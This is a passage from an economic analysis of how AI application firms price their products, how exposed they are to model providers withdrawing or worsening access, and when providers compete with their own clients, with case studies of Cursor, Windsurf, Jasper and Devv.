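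Which margin matters for a price cut depends on whether one customer or every customer gets it. If serving an extra token really costs 15 cents per dollar of sales, Anthropic could halve its price to one customer and still keep 70% of what that customer paid. A large application firm with a credible alternative therefore has room to negotiate a discount. Halving the price for everyone would be harder to afford, because Anthropic must also pay for the computing that the 15-cent figure excludes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the third-quarter adjusted operating margin as 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion. With no change in volume, a 20% price cut for all customers would produce a loss of about 11% of the reduced revenue.

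Lower prices bring more use. At an 85% margin, a 20% price cut keeps gross profit the same if customers buy 31% more tokens. At PitchBook's figure of 44%, they would have to buy 83% more. But extra use needs extra computing, and Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. When capacity is short, a provider has little reason to discount.

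A cautious central forecast for the example firm would have the frontier price falling by 20% to 30% a year, with larger savings only on work it has tested on cheaper models. These are rough figures based on the latest Fable and Astra price cuts rather than a long price series.

### Flat fees and the heaviest users

How a firm charges determines who pays when the forecast is wrong. A flat subscription is the easiest to sell because customers know the cost in advance, but the heaviest users pay no more than those who hardly open the product.

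The example firm lost $160 a month on each of its heaviest 1,000 customers when they used half of its tokens. If they use 60%, or 60 million tokens each, each customer's tokens cost $300 against a $100 fee, and the loss grows to $210. The other 9,000 cost about $22 each in tokens and leave the firm about $68 each. Across all 10,000 customers, the firm still makes $400,000, a 40% margin.

That average depends heavily on the mix of customers. If the number of heavy users doubled to 2,000 and the number of light users stayed the same, the margin would fall to 17%, and it would reach zero once heavy users made up about a quarter of all customers. A flat fee encourages this shift because it is a bargain for someone who plans to run agents all day, while someone who asks two questions a week may find a $20 chatbot good enough. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. It gets worse each time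 the firm raises the flat price to cover its losses, because light users are the first to leave.

Cursor's attempt to escape this in 2025 went badly. Its $20 monthly plan had included 500 fast requests, and a request to fix one line counted the same as one that set an agent to work on a whole project. In June it replaced the allowance with $20 worth of model use at the providers' API prices, alongside unlimited use of a mode in which Cursor chose the model. Some customers used up their allowance within a few requests to an expensive model and then faced unexpected charges. In early July the chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for how the company had explained the change and offered to refund those charges. The new price followed Cursor's costs more closely, but customers who had bought a fixed number of requests now had an allowance they could not easily count.

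Model providers cannot sustain unlimited use either. When Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code in July 2025, it mentioned a subscriber on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Microsoft's GitHub recently began billing for the tokens its AI uses. Rajaram notes that its old plan charged the same for a quick chat as for a long autonomous run.

### Charging by the seat

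Business software companies traditionally charge for each person who uses the product. This stops a client from putting its whole staff on one subscription, but each seat is still a flat fee. Charging by seat also creates a problem specific to AI, because if the product works well, the client may need fewer people to do the same job and so buy fewer seats.

A law office with ten seats pays the example firm $1,000 a month, and its tokens cost $500. If agents let four people do the work of ten with the same number of tokens, the office pays $400, while its tokens still cost $500 and other costs are $40. The firm's margin on this client falls from 40% to −35% because the product did what the client hoped. Charging by the seat therefore suits products that people use by hand, such as a search tool or a writing aid, but is a poor fit for agents that work unattended overnight.

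### Billing by the token

A firm that passes on its token costs with a mark-up is protected against both heavy users and long tasks. The providers have also moved toward charging by the token for their own products. OpenAI's help pages list token prices for ChatGPT use, and GPT-6 Astra costs $10 for input and $50 for output there, the same as through the API. Large customers who are used to such bills may accept them from an application firm too.

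But customers will also know what the tokens cost. Christina Cacioppo, who runs Vanta, a maker of security compliance software, told Rajaram that customers quickly spot a fourfold mark-up on a Claude token and ask, "Are you 4X as good as Claude?" That puts the firm in direct competition with its supplier. The example firm charges $100 for $50 of tokens, or twice the cost, so it would face a milder version of the question.

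Vanta has chosen to absorb the token cost for now. About a quarter of its customers use its agents, and Cacioppo believes raising this to three-quarters would noticeably improve retention. Like Snowflake, Vanta has an established product whose profits can subsidize its AI product.

Metering also gives customers a reason to use less. Tunguz cites Ramp data in which the top 1% of AI adopters cut their spending by 9.7% in August, though they still paid $7,205 per employee a month. A percentage mark-up also earns less per token when token prices fall. After a one-third price cut, the same tokens bring in a third less revenue, while the firm's salaries and rent stay the same.

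### Charging for results

Buyers care about getting a question answered or a contract reviewed, not about how many tokens it took. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. That rule is reasonable, but it can count a customer who gave up in frustration as one who got help, so a careful buyer will want to check a sample of conversations before paying.

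eesel, whose own pricing page is the source here, goes part of the way. It charges from $299 a month for 500 tickets or chats, about 60 cents each, with the model cost included. The buyer pays whether or not the answer solves the problem, so this is payment for work done and not strictly for a result. An engineer there says that some technical customers have left to build the same thing on Claude's API, only to find that "the token bill was the easy part". He has an obvious interest in telling that story. It still shows the limit on any such price: a customer with engineers will compare it with the cost of doing the job directly.

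With this method the firm bears the risk that a task takes longer than expected. Suppose nine tickets in ten cost 10 cents of model use and the tenth costs a dollar, in line with the tenfold variation between runs. The average cost is 19 cents, and a 60-cent price leaves a margin of 68%. If customers begin answering the easy tickets themselves and half of the remaining tickets are hard, the average cost rises to 55 cents and the margin drops to 8%.

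Rajaram advises charging for the closest thing to a result that the product controls. An AI sales tool can reliably deliver a personalised email, but whether a meeting follows depends on the client's offer and the prospect's timing. He points out that Google charges advertisers for each click, even though it had the data to charge for each sale. He also finds that big companies push unit prices down hard, so a firm selling to them needs a fixed platform fee as well. Small customers often prefer to pay almost entirely by use.

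### The same bad year under four prices

The example firm can test these methods against the year in which token use triples. In this scenario, customers go from 500 questions a month to 750, each question takes 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000, and the price per token falls by a third. Serving a customer who asks all 750 questions then costs $110. The last two columns assume instead that customers refuse to spend more than $100.

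| How the firm charges | Monthly revenue per customer | Gross margin | Questions a customer gets for $100 | Margin if customers stop at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee or seat, $100 | $100 | −10% | 750 | −10% |
| Tokens at twice their cost | $200 | 45% | 375 | 40% |
| 20 cents per question | $150 | 27% | 500 | 23% |
| $100 including 10 million tokens, then cost plus 20% | $180 | 39% | 250 | 57% |

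The prices that best protect the margin give a customer on a fixed budget the least. Under the last plan, she would get half as many questions as the year before for the same money, and would probably start looking elsewhere. Cursor's customers reacted to a similar experience. Charging per question gives her the 500 questions for $100 that she originally bought and still leaves the firm a margin, though a thinner one than before.

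A sensible plan for the example firm is therefore $100 for up to 500 questions and 20 cents for each additional question, with contracts short enough to change the rate if answers keep getting longer. It could offer long agent jobs separately, at a higher price set after measuring their cost. The difficulty would be the 1,000 heaviest users, who each use 60 million tokens a month, or about 3,000 questions. Each one's monthly bill would rise from $100 to $600, for tokens they could buy from the provider for $300. Many would leave or demand a discount. If all of them left, revenue would fall by 10% and the margin would rise to 68%, but the firm would have lost its most committed users to its own supplier.

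## Testing what happens if a model provider withdraws or worsens access

The forecasts of the example firm's model bill assumed that its provider would keep selling it the same model on the same terms. The firm has only one provider, so if that provider stops selling to it, the firm has no product until it finds a replacement. An outsider can test for this risk by supposing that each supplier in turn changes its terms or leaves, and then working out what the firm could still sell, how soon and at what margin.

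### What a provider can change

A firm's model bill can rise even if the provider's list price stays the same. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic's pricing page, which states that Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the example firm moved from an older Claude model to one of these at the same $5 per million tokens, its model bill would rise from $50 to $65 per customer, and its gross margin would fall from 40% to 25%.

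Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. A lower cap slows a product at busy times even if the price stays the same.

Service can worsen without any decision by the provider. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a fault at its model supplier on 16 July that lasted about four and a half hours. Requests to Fable 5 through Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, failed 1.4% of the time on average, peaking at almost 31%. Users who picked another model avoided the problem.

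Sometimes a provider lowers quality on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5's answers when it suspected a customer was using them to train a competing model, according to todai (2026), a daily digest of AI news. Anthropic now sends such requests to an older model and tells the customer. Before that change, an application firm collecting answers to train its own model could have seen its product get worse without knowing why.

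A new model can also bring new terms. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. GitHub (2026) noted that no other Claude model in Copilot required this. An application firm that has promised a hospital that nobody will store its records would have to renegotiate before offering the hospital Fable 5.

Providers also restrict who may buy. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies were based. Providers retire old models, too. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice, so customers have time to test a successor but cannot keep using the original.

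Standard contracts require little notice. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it end an agreement for any reason, or raise its published prices, with 30 days' notice. It could also suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which may give longer notice but can also add grounds for ending supply.

### Four interruptions

Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Cursor, lost most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf didn't have enough Claude capacity from other hosts, so it stopped offering the models to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut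 the price of using Google's Gemini. The OpenAI purchase then collapsed, and Windsurf regained access to Claude in July, after about six weeks, because Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought it instead.

Anthropic next restricted tools that ran on its customers' subscriptions. OpenCode and several other independent coding tools let people log in with a Claude subscription, so the user's flat monthly fee covered the tool's tokens. Anthropic blocked such logins without warning in January 2026. In April it gave subscribers about a day's notice that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw, a popular agent, and similar outside products. Users could continue by paying for what they used, so these tools kept their access to the model but lost a subsidy that Anthropic had never promised them. If the blogger ethanding is right that Claude Code's subscribers paid about a fifth as much per token as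 Cursor did, the same work could cost five times as much without the subsidy.

The third interruption came from the US government, which ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that the company considered minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

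GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day, three days after adding it, while the older Claude models kept working. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own products the next day. Montti reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Few application firms can have relied heavily on such a new model, so the damage was probably small. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would do far more damage.

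After SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because of the record of two businesses SpaceX now owns, Twitter and xAI. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had also violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, but said it would not supply any new models during that period.

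Cursor's users never lost the OpenAI models they already had. OpenAI extended the shutoff deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how customers use its models and their output. Still, the company behind Cursor spent three months not knowing whether it could keep OpenAI's models.

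### How 5% of traffic can understate dependence

Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, by Shah and Kalia, quotes Musk's response: "I couldn't care less." A negotiating company has good reason to make a supplier sound unimportant, and the 5% figure is consistent with very different levels of dependence.

If 5% of requests go to OpenAI, they could come from 5% of customers who use only OpenAI, or from nearly all customers occasionally. If each customer sends 100 requests a month and each request has a 5% chance of going to OpenAI, the chance that a customer uses OpenAI at least once that month is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The requests that go to OpenAI may also be the hardest ones, which customers sent there after another model failed.

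Current traffic also doesn't reflect future models. If OpenAI had released a much better coding model that October, Cursor's rivals could have offered it but Cursor could not have. A supplier with 5% of traffic may be the main alternative to the supplier with 60%, so losing it would weaken the firm's position in its next price negotiation with the larger supplier.

Customers can make up for some of the loss themselves. Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. According to Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), this would have kept GPT models in Cursor's chat but not in its autocomplete, which runs on Cursor's own models. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that several of the most convenient features work only when Cursor supplies the model. This arrangement suits programmers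 better than lawyers, few of whom want to manage a second account with a bill that changes every month.

The share of revenue from customers who would notice if the supplier disappeared is a better measure of dependence than traffic. The firm can estimate this share by switching the supplier off for a small random group of customers for a week, then comparing their complaints, repeated requests and cancellations with everyone else's.

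### Running the test on the example firm

The firm first lists every feature and the suppliers it depends on, including hosts. It then blocks one supplier on a private copy of the product and runs a few hundred real customer tasks through the replacement. Graders score the answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which. The firm also records the cost of each task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work.

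If the best replacement costs the example firm $7 per million tokens instead of $5, its model bill rises to $70 per customer, its margin falls to 20%, and its monthly gross profit halves to $200,000 even if no customers leave. At $9 per million tokens the margin would be zero, so the firm passes the supplier test only if a model its customers accept costs less than that.

The firm also has to measure how long a switch takes. Suppose its engineers need 42 days to rewrite the instructions, repeat the tests and fix what fails. The table applies the notice periods above to a firm that has not prepared and refunds customers for each day the product is unavailable.

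| Interruption | Notice | Days without a product | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order, access restored after 19 days | none | 19 | $633,000 |
| Cut like Windsurf's | 5 days | 37 | $1,233,000 |
| Ordinary termination | 30 days | 12 | $400,000 |
| Retirement of a model | 60 days | 0 | none |
| Wind-down like the one planned for Cursor | 76 days | 0 | none |

The first row assumes that the firm cannot do what GitHub did and fall back on an older model from the same provider. In every row, savings on tokens the firm no longer buys offset half of the refunds, so an access cut like Windsurf's would leave it about $617,000 worse off.

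Keeping a tested replacement ready also takes half an engineer's time, which costs $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. Counting only the $617,000, the replacement is worth paying for if the chance of such a cut is above about 19% a year. If a fifth of the customers also left for good, the firm would lose another $960,000 of gross profit over the following year, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. These thresholds are a rough guide because nobody knows the real chance of a cut, but a firm that might sell itself to a provider's rival should assume that it is high.

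A second supplier helps less if the same event can remove both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Suppose two American providers each have a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If half of each provider's risk comes from an order that would cover both, the chance is a little over 5%. An open-weight model on the firm's own or rented machines would protect against such an order better than a second American API.

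### How many firms can switch, and how fast they do

Using several models is common, at least among large companies. In a16z's 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

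Total use can also change quickly. Tunguz reports that by April 2026 the weekly volume of xAI's models had fallen 90% from its peak, as customers found better or cheaper ones. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers that same month, for the first time in Ramp's data.

But new customers and extra spending by companies that use several providers can shift market shares a lot even if few companies switch. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing provider. The executives in a16z's survey also said that agents make switching harder, because staff spend months adjusting instructions and checks to one model.

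These surveys mostly covered companies that use AI, and application firms may switch models faster because running models is their main business. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Evidence that a firm can do this is more useful than a list of signed contracts. An investor could ask when the firm last switched, how long it took, and how many customers complained.

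### Bargaining with a provider

Anthropic could lose almost any single customer without much harm. According to Sacra's figures, which draw on the amended prospectus, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the top five together accounted for about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half, so the largest buyers' share is falling as Anthropic grows.

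The example firm spends $6 million a year on tokens. If it bought them from Anthropic, it would be a large customer, since the 11,900 or so customers that spend at least $100,000 average about $2.2 million. But Anthropic earned $6 million about every 47 minutes in the third quarter. The firm could probably negotiate a volume discount, but not a change to the standard terms.

Buying at scale did not protect Cursor from OpenAI's notice either. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* calls it one of the largest buyers of other companies' models, and Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said it had treated OpenAI as neutral infrastructure. Having another supplier was more useful, and a firm's best protection may be that a rival provider wants its traffic. Shah and Kalia report that within hours of the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised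 more computing for Claude in Cursor.

Customers are not tied to Anthropic for long either. At the end of September, they had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic earned in that quarter. Either side can leave easily, but the example firm has only one provider and Anthropic has millions of other customers.

Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its nine-month revenue, about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic enforced those rules more strictly, an application firm could lose access because of what its users had done. The firm should be able to identify and block an offending user before the provider blocks the whole firm.

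### What the law covers

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, helps customers leave a cloud provider. The provider cannot require more than two months' notice, must normally complete the move within 30 days and must let the customer take its data. From 12 January 2027 it can no longer charge for switching. Courts have yet to settle whether a model API counts as a cloud service under the Act, though the definition, on-demand access to shared computing resources, looks broad enough. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, these rules do not protect customers whose provider cuts them off.

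Another part of the Act comes closer. It presumes a term is unfair if one company imposes it on another and the term allows termination at unreasonably short notice, given how easily the other could find a comparable service. But that part covers access to and use of data, so an application firm would have to persuade a court that it applies to renting a model. It also makes an exception for serious grounds, and OpenAI would presumably have claimed such grounds in Cursor's case.

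Competition law can require a company to keep supplying a rival, but usually only if the company dominates its market. Lawyers call it foreclosure when a supplier weakens rivals that need its product by raising prices, lowering quality or refusing to sell. In the EU, a market share above 50% is strong evidence of dominance. According to AllMind, Menlo's November 2025 survey found that Anthropic received 40% of American companies' spending on language models and 54% of their spending on coding models. A regulator that treated coding models as a separate market could therefore have a case. Anthropic could answer that its overall share was only 12% in 2023, so its lead could disappear as quickly as it grew.

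European law is fairly generous to customers of a dominant provider. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing to let an outside app work with a platform built for outside developers, even if the app could survive without it. European courts also treat a margin squeeze, in which a dominant supplier's wholesale and retail prices leave rivals no profit, as an offence in itself. The US Supreme Court refused to do so in *linkLine*. American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception, from a 1985 case about ski resorts, concerned a monopolist that ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival to hurt it.

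Some national laws apply even when the supplier is not dominant. French law makes a company liable if it abruptly ends an established business relationship without written notice that reflects how long the relationship lasted. German law protects firms that depend on a supplier and have no adequate alternative. These protections may not apply if another country's law governs the contract, and they would not have restored access to Fable 5 while the American order was in force.

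Most application firms will therefore have only the notice they negotiate. The example firm needs 42 days to switch, so 30 days' notice is too short and 60 would be enough. It should also ask for access to new models during the notice period, which Cursor did not get. If its founders hope to sell the company, they should try to remove any clause that lets the provider cancel after a change of owner, because a buyer that competes with the provider would pay less for a product that might lose its model.

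## Judging whether the model provider will sell the same product

A notice period gives an application firm time to change model providers, but it doesn't stop the provider from selling the same product to the same customers. Whether the provider gains by doing that depends mostly on whose model those customers were using before.

### What one customer is worth to the provider

Suppose the example firm's provider charges $5 per million tokens and spends $0.75 on the computing to process them, the 15 cents per dollar of sales implied by Anthropic's 85% margin. An average customer uses 10 million tokens a month. The example firm pays the provider $50 for those tokens, and the provider spends $7.50 processing them, which leaves it $42.50 a month.

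Suppose the provider launches its own version at $20 a month and, like the example firm, spends $10 per customer on hosting, payment fees and support. It earns $2.50 a month on each subscriber. It gains that full amount when a subscriber switches from a firm that rents another provider's model. When a subscriber switches from the example firm, the provider gives up $42.50 to earn $2.50, which leaves it $40 a month worse off.

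| Price of the provider's product | Gain on a customer from another provider's client | Gain on a customer from its own client | Entry pays if its own clients supply less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.50 | −$40.00 | 6% of its customers |
| $40 | $22.50 | −$20.00 | 53% |
| $60 | $42.50 | $0 | 100% |
| $100 | $82.50 | $40.00 | any share |

If the provider takes a customer from its client, the example firm, it loses the $50 the firm paid it for tokens and takes on $10 of other costs, while its computing costs stay the same. It therefore breaks even at a price of $60, which is also what the firm spends to serve that customer. Unless the provider can serve the customer for less than the firm does, the firm could match any price that would make the switch worthwhile for the provider. A $20 product makes sense only if nearly all its customers come from elsewhere, including people who had never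 paid for an AI product.

A provider with a large share of the token market therefore has more to lose by selling the same product. If it sells 40% of the tokens that application firms buy, the share Menlo estimated for Anthropic among American companies, and draws customers from those firms in the same proportion, it breaks even at $34.50.

A rival provider may enter the market anyway, in which case holding back doesn't preserve the $42.50. If the customer has an even chance of leaving for the rival's product, the expected loss falls to $21.25 and the provider breaks even at $38.75 on customers of its own clients. Once one provider has entered a market, the others have less reason to stay out, which may be why Google so often followed Apple into app markets.

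The example firm can also respond by moving its traffic, as Spellbook did, which would cost the provider $425,000 a month. To replace that money, the provider would need 170,000 customers from outside its own client base at $20, or about 19,000 at $40. This threat works only if the firm has tested a replacement model.

### Giving rivals worse service

A provider can also favour its own product without cutting the price, by giving rivals slower or less reliable service. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this kind of foreclosure pays. The model has one provider, which sells API access to several developers and runs an application of its own. Customers judge each application by its price and its quality, where

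quality = α × service + (1 − α) × effort

Service covers the speed, reliability, length limits and features that the developer gets from the provider. Effort is the developer's own work on the product, and α is the share of quality that depends on service. Besanson sets α by judgement at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding tools and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing.

The provider moves first, setting the price of access, the service it gives its own application and the service it gives everyone else. Developers then decide whether to enter, how much effort to make and what to charge. The provider gives its own application better service if

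α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the provider's gain from winning customers. It rises with the provider's profit per customer (m) and depends on the market shares of its own application (S) and of each rival (s). The right side is the access revenue it loses when poor service drives developers away, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a developer enters, η is how strongly that chance responds to service, and q is the service that rivals receive. The provider therefore has more reason to discriminate against rivals where the model accounts for most of the product's quality and the provider's own application is very profitable, and less where it earns a lot from access or developers can easily leave. Having a second supplier makes it easier for an application firm to leave, which raises η.

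The condition probably overstates a provider's incentive to sell the same product if the provider charges by the token. In Besanson's model each developer pays a flat fee for access, so the provider loses nothing when a customer moves from a rival's application to its own, as long as the rival stays in business. The example firm's provider charges by the token, so it would lose $42.50. Besanson also assumes a single provider, but accepts that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive.

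The published estimates are less reliable than the reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, Besanson reports a service gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. The formula can't produce the figure for Google. Market shares add up to at most 1, so S × (1 − S + s) is never more than 0.5. With the values given for Google, 0.8 for α and 0.4 for m, the largest possible gap is 0.16, even before subtracting lost access revenue. The model is useful for comparing situations, but not for measuring how much any provider discriminates.

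As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than the rival coding tools that rent its models. Besanson's paper proposes a test that an application firm could run on a small scale, sending identical requests through the provider's own product and through the API at the same time of day and comparing delays, errors and limits over several months. Some differences would not show favoritism, because the provider's own product includes instructions and tools that the API lacks.

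In a two-period version of the model, the provider treats developers equally while they are building on its service. Once leaving has become expensive, it worsens the service to just short of the point where they would leave. By that logic, a firm that would have to spend $120,000 to change AI models would accept terms that cost it nearly $10,000 a month for a year.

### Profiting from clients without competing with them

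A provider can also take much of its clients' profit without selling a competing product. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two rival firms that fine-tune the same provider's model on their own data. They give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI models for legal work.

The provider first sets two prices, one for each unit of training data and one for each question the product answers. Each firm then chooses how much data to use, which determines its product's quality. The firm pays to prepare the data and the provider pays to train on it, and both costs rise faster than the amount of data. After seeing each other's quality, the firms set their prices and sell. A firm wins more customers if its product is cheaper or better than its rival's, and the model sets customers' sensitivity to price and to quality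 separately.

If customers become more sensitive to quality, the provider always gains and both firms always lose, because each firm buys more training data to keep up with the other and the provider charges more for it. In an illustrative case, customers at first ignore differences between the two products, then weigh a difference in quality as heavily as quality itself. The firms use 71% more data, and its price per unit nearly quadruples. The provider's profit rises by 14%, while each firm's falls by 11%. These figures assume cost coefficients of 1.5 for training and 2 for preparing data, an unimproved model with a quality of zero, and customers who don't compare the firms' prices.

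Price competition can raise the firms' profits. When product prices fall, the firms gain less from improving quality, so they buy less data, and the provider cuts its training price to win back some of their business. The firms can save more from that cut than they lose in revenue. A fall in the provider's computing costs always raises its own profit, but it lowers the firms' profits if computing was expensive to begin with, because they spend more on outdoing each other.

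The provider in this model never enters its clients' market, so the results don't show when it would. They do suggest it has a reason to stay out, because it already profits from its clients' rivalry. Its power to raise prices depends on the assumption that the firms can't switch to another provider or an open-weight AI model. If they could, they would keep more of their profit. The model also ignores the provider's cost of answering questions, which is most of what the example firm's provider spends on that firm.

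### Buying the application firm

A provider that wants its client's customers can also buy the client. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines such a merger between a model developer and an application firm over two periods.

In the first period the developer sets a fee for each unit of use. It also decides how much to publish, such as documentation, tools or the model's weights, to make its model easier to adapt. The application firm then spends money adapting the model, and a better-adapted product gets more use. That use teaches the firm how to adapt this particular model more cheaply. In the second period another developer offers a competing model at a low fee, and the firm picks whichever earns it more. At equal fees it stays with the original developer if

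k × Q ≥ η

where Q is first-period use, k is how much the firm learns from each unit of use, and η is how much the developer published. Publishing more makes the firm likelier to leave, because the published material also helps it adapt the competitor's model.

A merger removes the fee between the two companies, so the product gets more investment. But it also ties the product to the owner's model, even when the competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. With the values Xu and colleagues use in their charts, the merger raises first-period investment from 3.1 to 6.25 units. If the firm learns nothing from use, the merger cuts second-period investment from 14.1 to 6.25 units.

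A merger raises the companies' joint profit if the merged firm's first-period experience cuts the cost of adapting the same model by more than about 44%. Users gain only if the cut exceeds about 52%, so between those figures the merger is profitable but makes the product worse for users. An outsider can apply this by asking how much of a firm's know-how would survive a change of model. If most of it would be lost, the model's owner has more reason to buy the firm, and the firm is less able to refuse.

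SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor but kept selling OpenAI's models in it. Xu and colleagues find that such access to outside models reduces any harm from a merger. Their economic model includes only one application firm, so it can't show whether a merged company would squeeze others. It also assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable, which is true in only some markets.

### What happened when providers entered

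Jasper lost its main selling point to ChatGPT, a general product that wasn't aimed at it. Investors had valued the company at $1.5 billion for a tool that wrote marketing copy with GPT-3. According to *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* ("Live for only 180 days: the AI application bubble bursts"), a June 2026 review by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), ChatGPT made writing such copy a basic function. Jasper laid off staff, replaced its chief executive and moved into marketing software for large companies. OpenAI risked losing the fees Jasper paid it, but these were small compared with what it gained, because most ChatGPT users had never been customers of any company that built on OpenAI's models.

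Anthropic had more to lose in coding, because Cursor was a large buyer of its models. But Cursor also sold other providers' models, and OpenAI was pursuing the same programmers with Codex, so not launching its own coding product might not have kept those customers on Claude. 祝 writes that Cursor proved the demand before Anthropic launched Claude Code, which developers gradually came to prefer. Besanson reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, nine months after its full launch. Anthropic's low subscription price also hurt Cursor's margin, though Cursor kept growing until its sale.

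Anthropic's competition with Figma, a design software company, shows that partnering with a model provider is weak protection. While the two companies were deepening their cooperation, an Anthropic executive resigned from Figma's board and Anthropic released Claude Design, a product for Figma's core market. 祝 gives no figures for customers lost, so the case shows that Anthropic was willing to compete with a partner, but not how much this hurt Figma. Figma is also an established company that sold its software long before it added rented models.

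Better models hurt Devv's business before any rival product arrived. Zhang Jiayuan launched Devv in November 2023 as a search tool for programmers. It found answers in GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow and cited its sources, which ChatGPT often failed to do, and it earned several hundred thousand dollars in half a year. He expected to spend one or two years on search before moving on to writing code. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the tasks in the company's internal coding test, and programmers began to skip search and let the model write the code. The search business had lasted about six months. Devv moved into tools that build apps from a written description, but coding agents and general agents were both entering that market by then. Devv stopped expanding in mid-2025.

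Investors' expectations can hurt a firm before its customers leave. Another founder in 祝's investigation sold a product that turned written instructions into automated workflows. At its peak it earned several hundred thousand dollars a month, and 70% to 80% of customers renewed. But investors refused to fund the next round because they believed "skills", reusable instructions that agents can load, would replace such products.

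In China, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all launched office agents in 2026. The research firm Analysys tracked 17 such products for personal computers and found that traffic roughly tripled between March and June. The three large companies' products accounted for two-thirds of the increase. An investor told 祝 that fewer than ten of the several dozen start-up projects in the field at the beginning of the year were still going. Some founders had become resellers of Tencent's product, WorkBuddy.

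If total traffic tripled and the other 14 products received a third of the increase, their combined traffic still rose by at least two-thirds. But they couldn't match WorkBuddy's free credits. Each free user gets credits worth about 25 yuan a month, which 祝 calculates would come to 25 million yuan a month for a million users. That is the price of the credits, and a company that runs its own model pays only the cost of computing. At the example firm's prices, a provider can give away $5 of tokens at a cost of 75 cents, while an application firm would pay the full $5.

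### Firms that grew despite a provider's product

These cases mostly involve general tools. Providers also sell products for specialised professions, and Haldar takes Anthropic's products for finance, law and healthcare as a sign that specialising no longer protects a start-up. The results so far are more encouraging for the start-ups than Haldar suggests.

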